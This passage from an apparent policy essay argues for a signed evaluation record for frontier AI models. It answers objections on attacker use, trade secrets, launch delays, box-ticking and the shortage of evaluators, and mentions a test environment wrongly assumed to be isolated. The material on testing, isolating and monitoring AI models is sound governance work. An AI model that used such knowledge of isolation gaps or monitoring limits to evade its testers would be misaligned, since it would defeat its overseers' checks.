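If Irregular had filled in a record, it would presumably have attested in good faith, but wrongly, that the environment was isolated. The evidence for that claim would have mattered more than the signature. For example, a tester could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the environment before starting, and recorded the result. Developers also rely on what evaluators tell them, so evaluators should sign attestations too. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees the scope of such tests, sets rules for isolating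 and stopping them, and arranges for partners to report incidents.

### Objections

A completed record would be useful to an attacker because it describes a model's weaknesses and names the people who know about them. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting access by need and by time, and assigning each security measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. Larch's developer could keep the technical details of unfixed weaknesses in a separate file and give only a reference number in the main record. Omitting the weaknesses would keep a leak from exposing them, but it would also hide them from the evaluator, who has to test them.

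Trade secrets cause more difficulty. The contract excerpts from OpenAI make even the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator could not publish a record like Larch's without permission. One excerpt lifts the restriction after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, which is too late to help anyone judge a launch. But version identifiers, deadlines and expiry dates reveal very little. When a developer refuses to answer a question about training, the record can mark the answer as withheld and list the conclusions that depend on it. A public version could keep those marks.

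Filling in the record should not delay a launch much. METR got answers to the most critical parts of its checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within five days. Retesting takes longer, and developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, so evaluators could not finish a full evaluation after every adjustment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A retest after a small change could concentrate on the same kinds of results. The evaluator should have a say in what counts as small, because a developer with a launch date will be tempted to call every change small. If there is no time even for a short retest, the developer can still release the model and state that the evaluation covered an earlier version.

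People may also fill in the form without thinking, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) discuss a similar criticism of ethics checklists, that people who complete one may assume they have met the ethical requirement. In their training sessions, they use a deliberately incomplete checklist and have groups debate which problems are most serious. This is a sensible way to teach, though it does not show that a checklist prevents harm. For Larch, the evaluator could choose two attestations at random and ask to see all the evidence behind them. Signatories would then have a reason to prepare every answer properly, because they wouldn't know which ones the evaluator would choose.

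The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few evaluators. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to read and respond to all of developers' safety claims. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report, the results of testing OpenAI's monitoring system, and its study of Anthropic's acceleration. A record for every new checkpoint could easily add to the material that goes unread.

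Developers can reduce the burden by keeping the record to a few pages, listing the most serious open items first and marking changes since the last version. They could also reserve the full record for models that are close to a danger threshold or will run with little supervision, including models for internal use. Evaluators could use AI to compare successive records, but METR's trouble with unreliable AI analysis in August suggests that a person should still read the incidents and open items. Completing the record brings some of the benefit before an evaluator reads it, because the developer has to search its own files.
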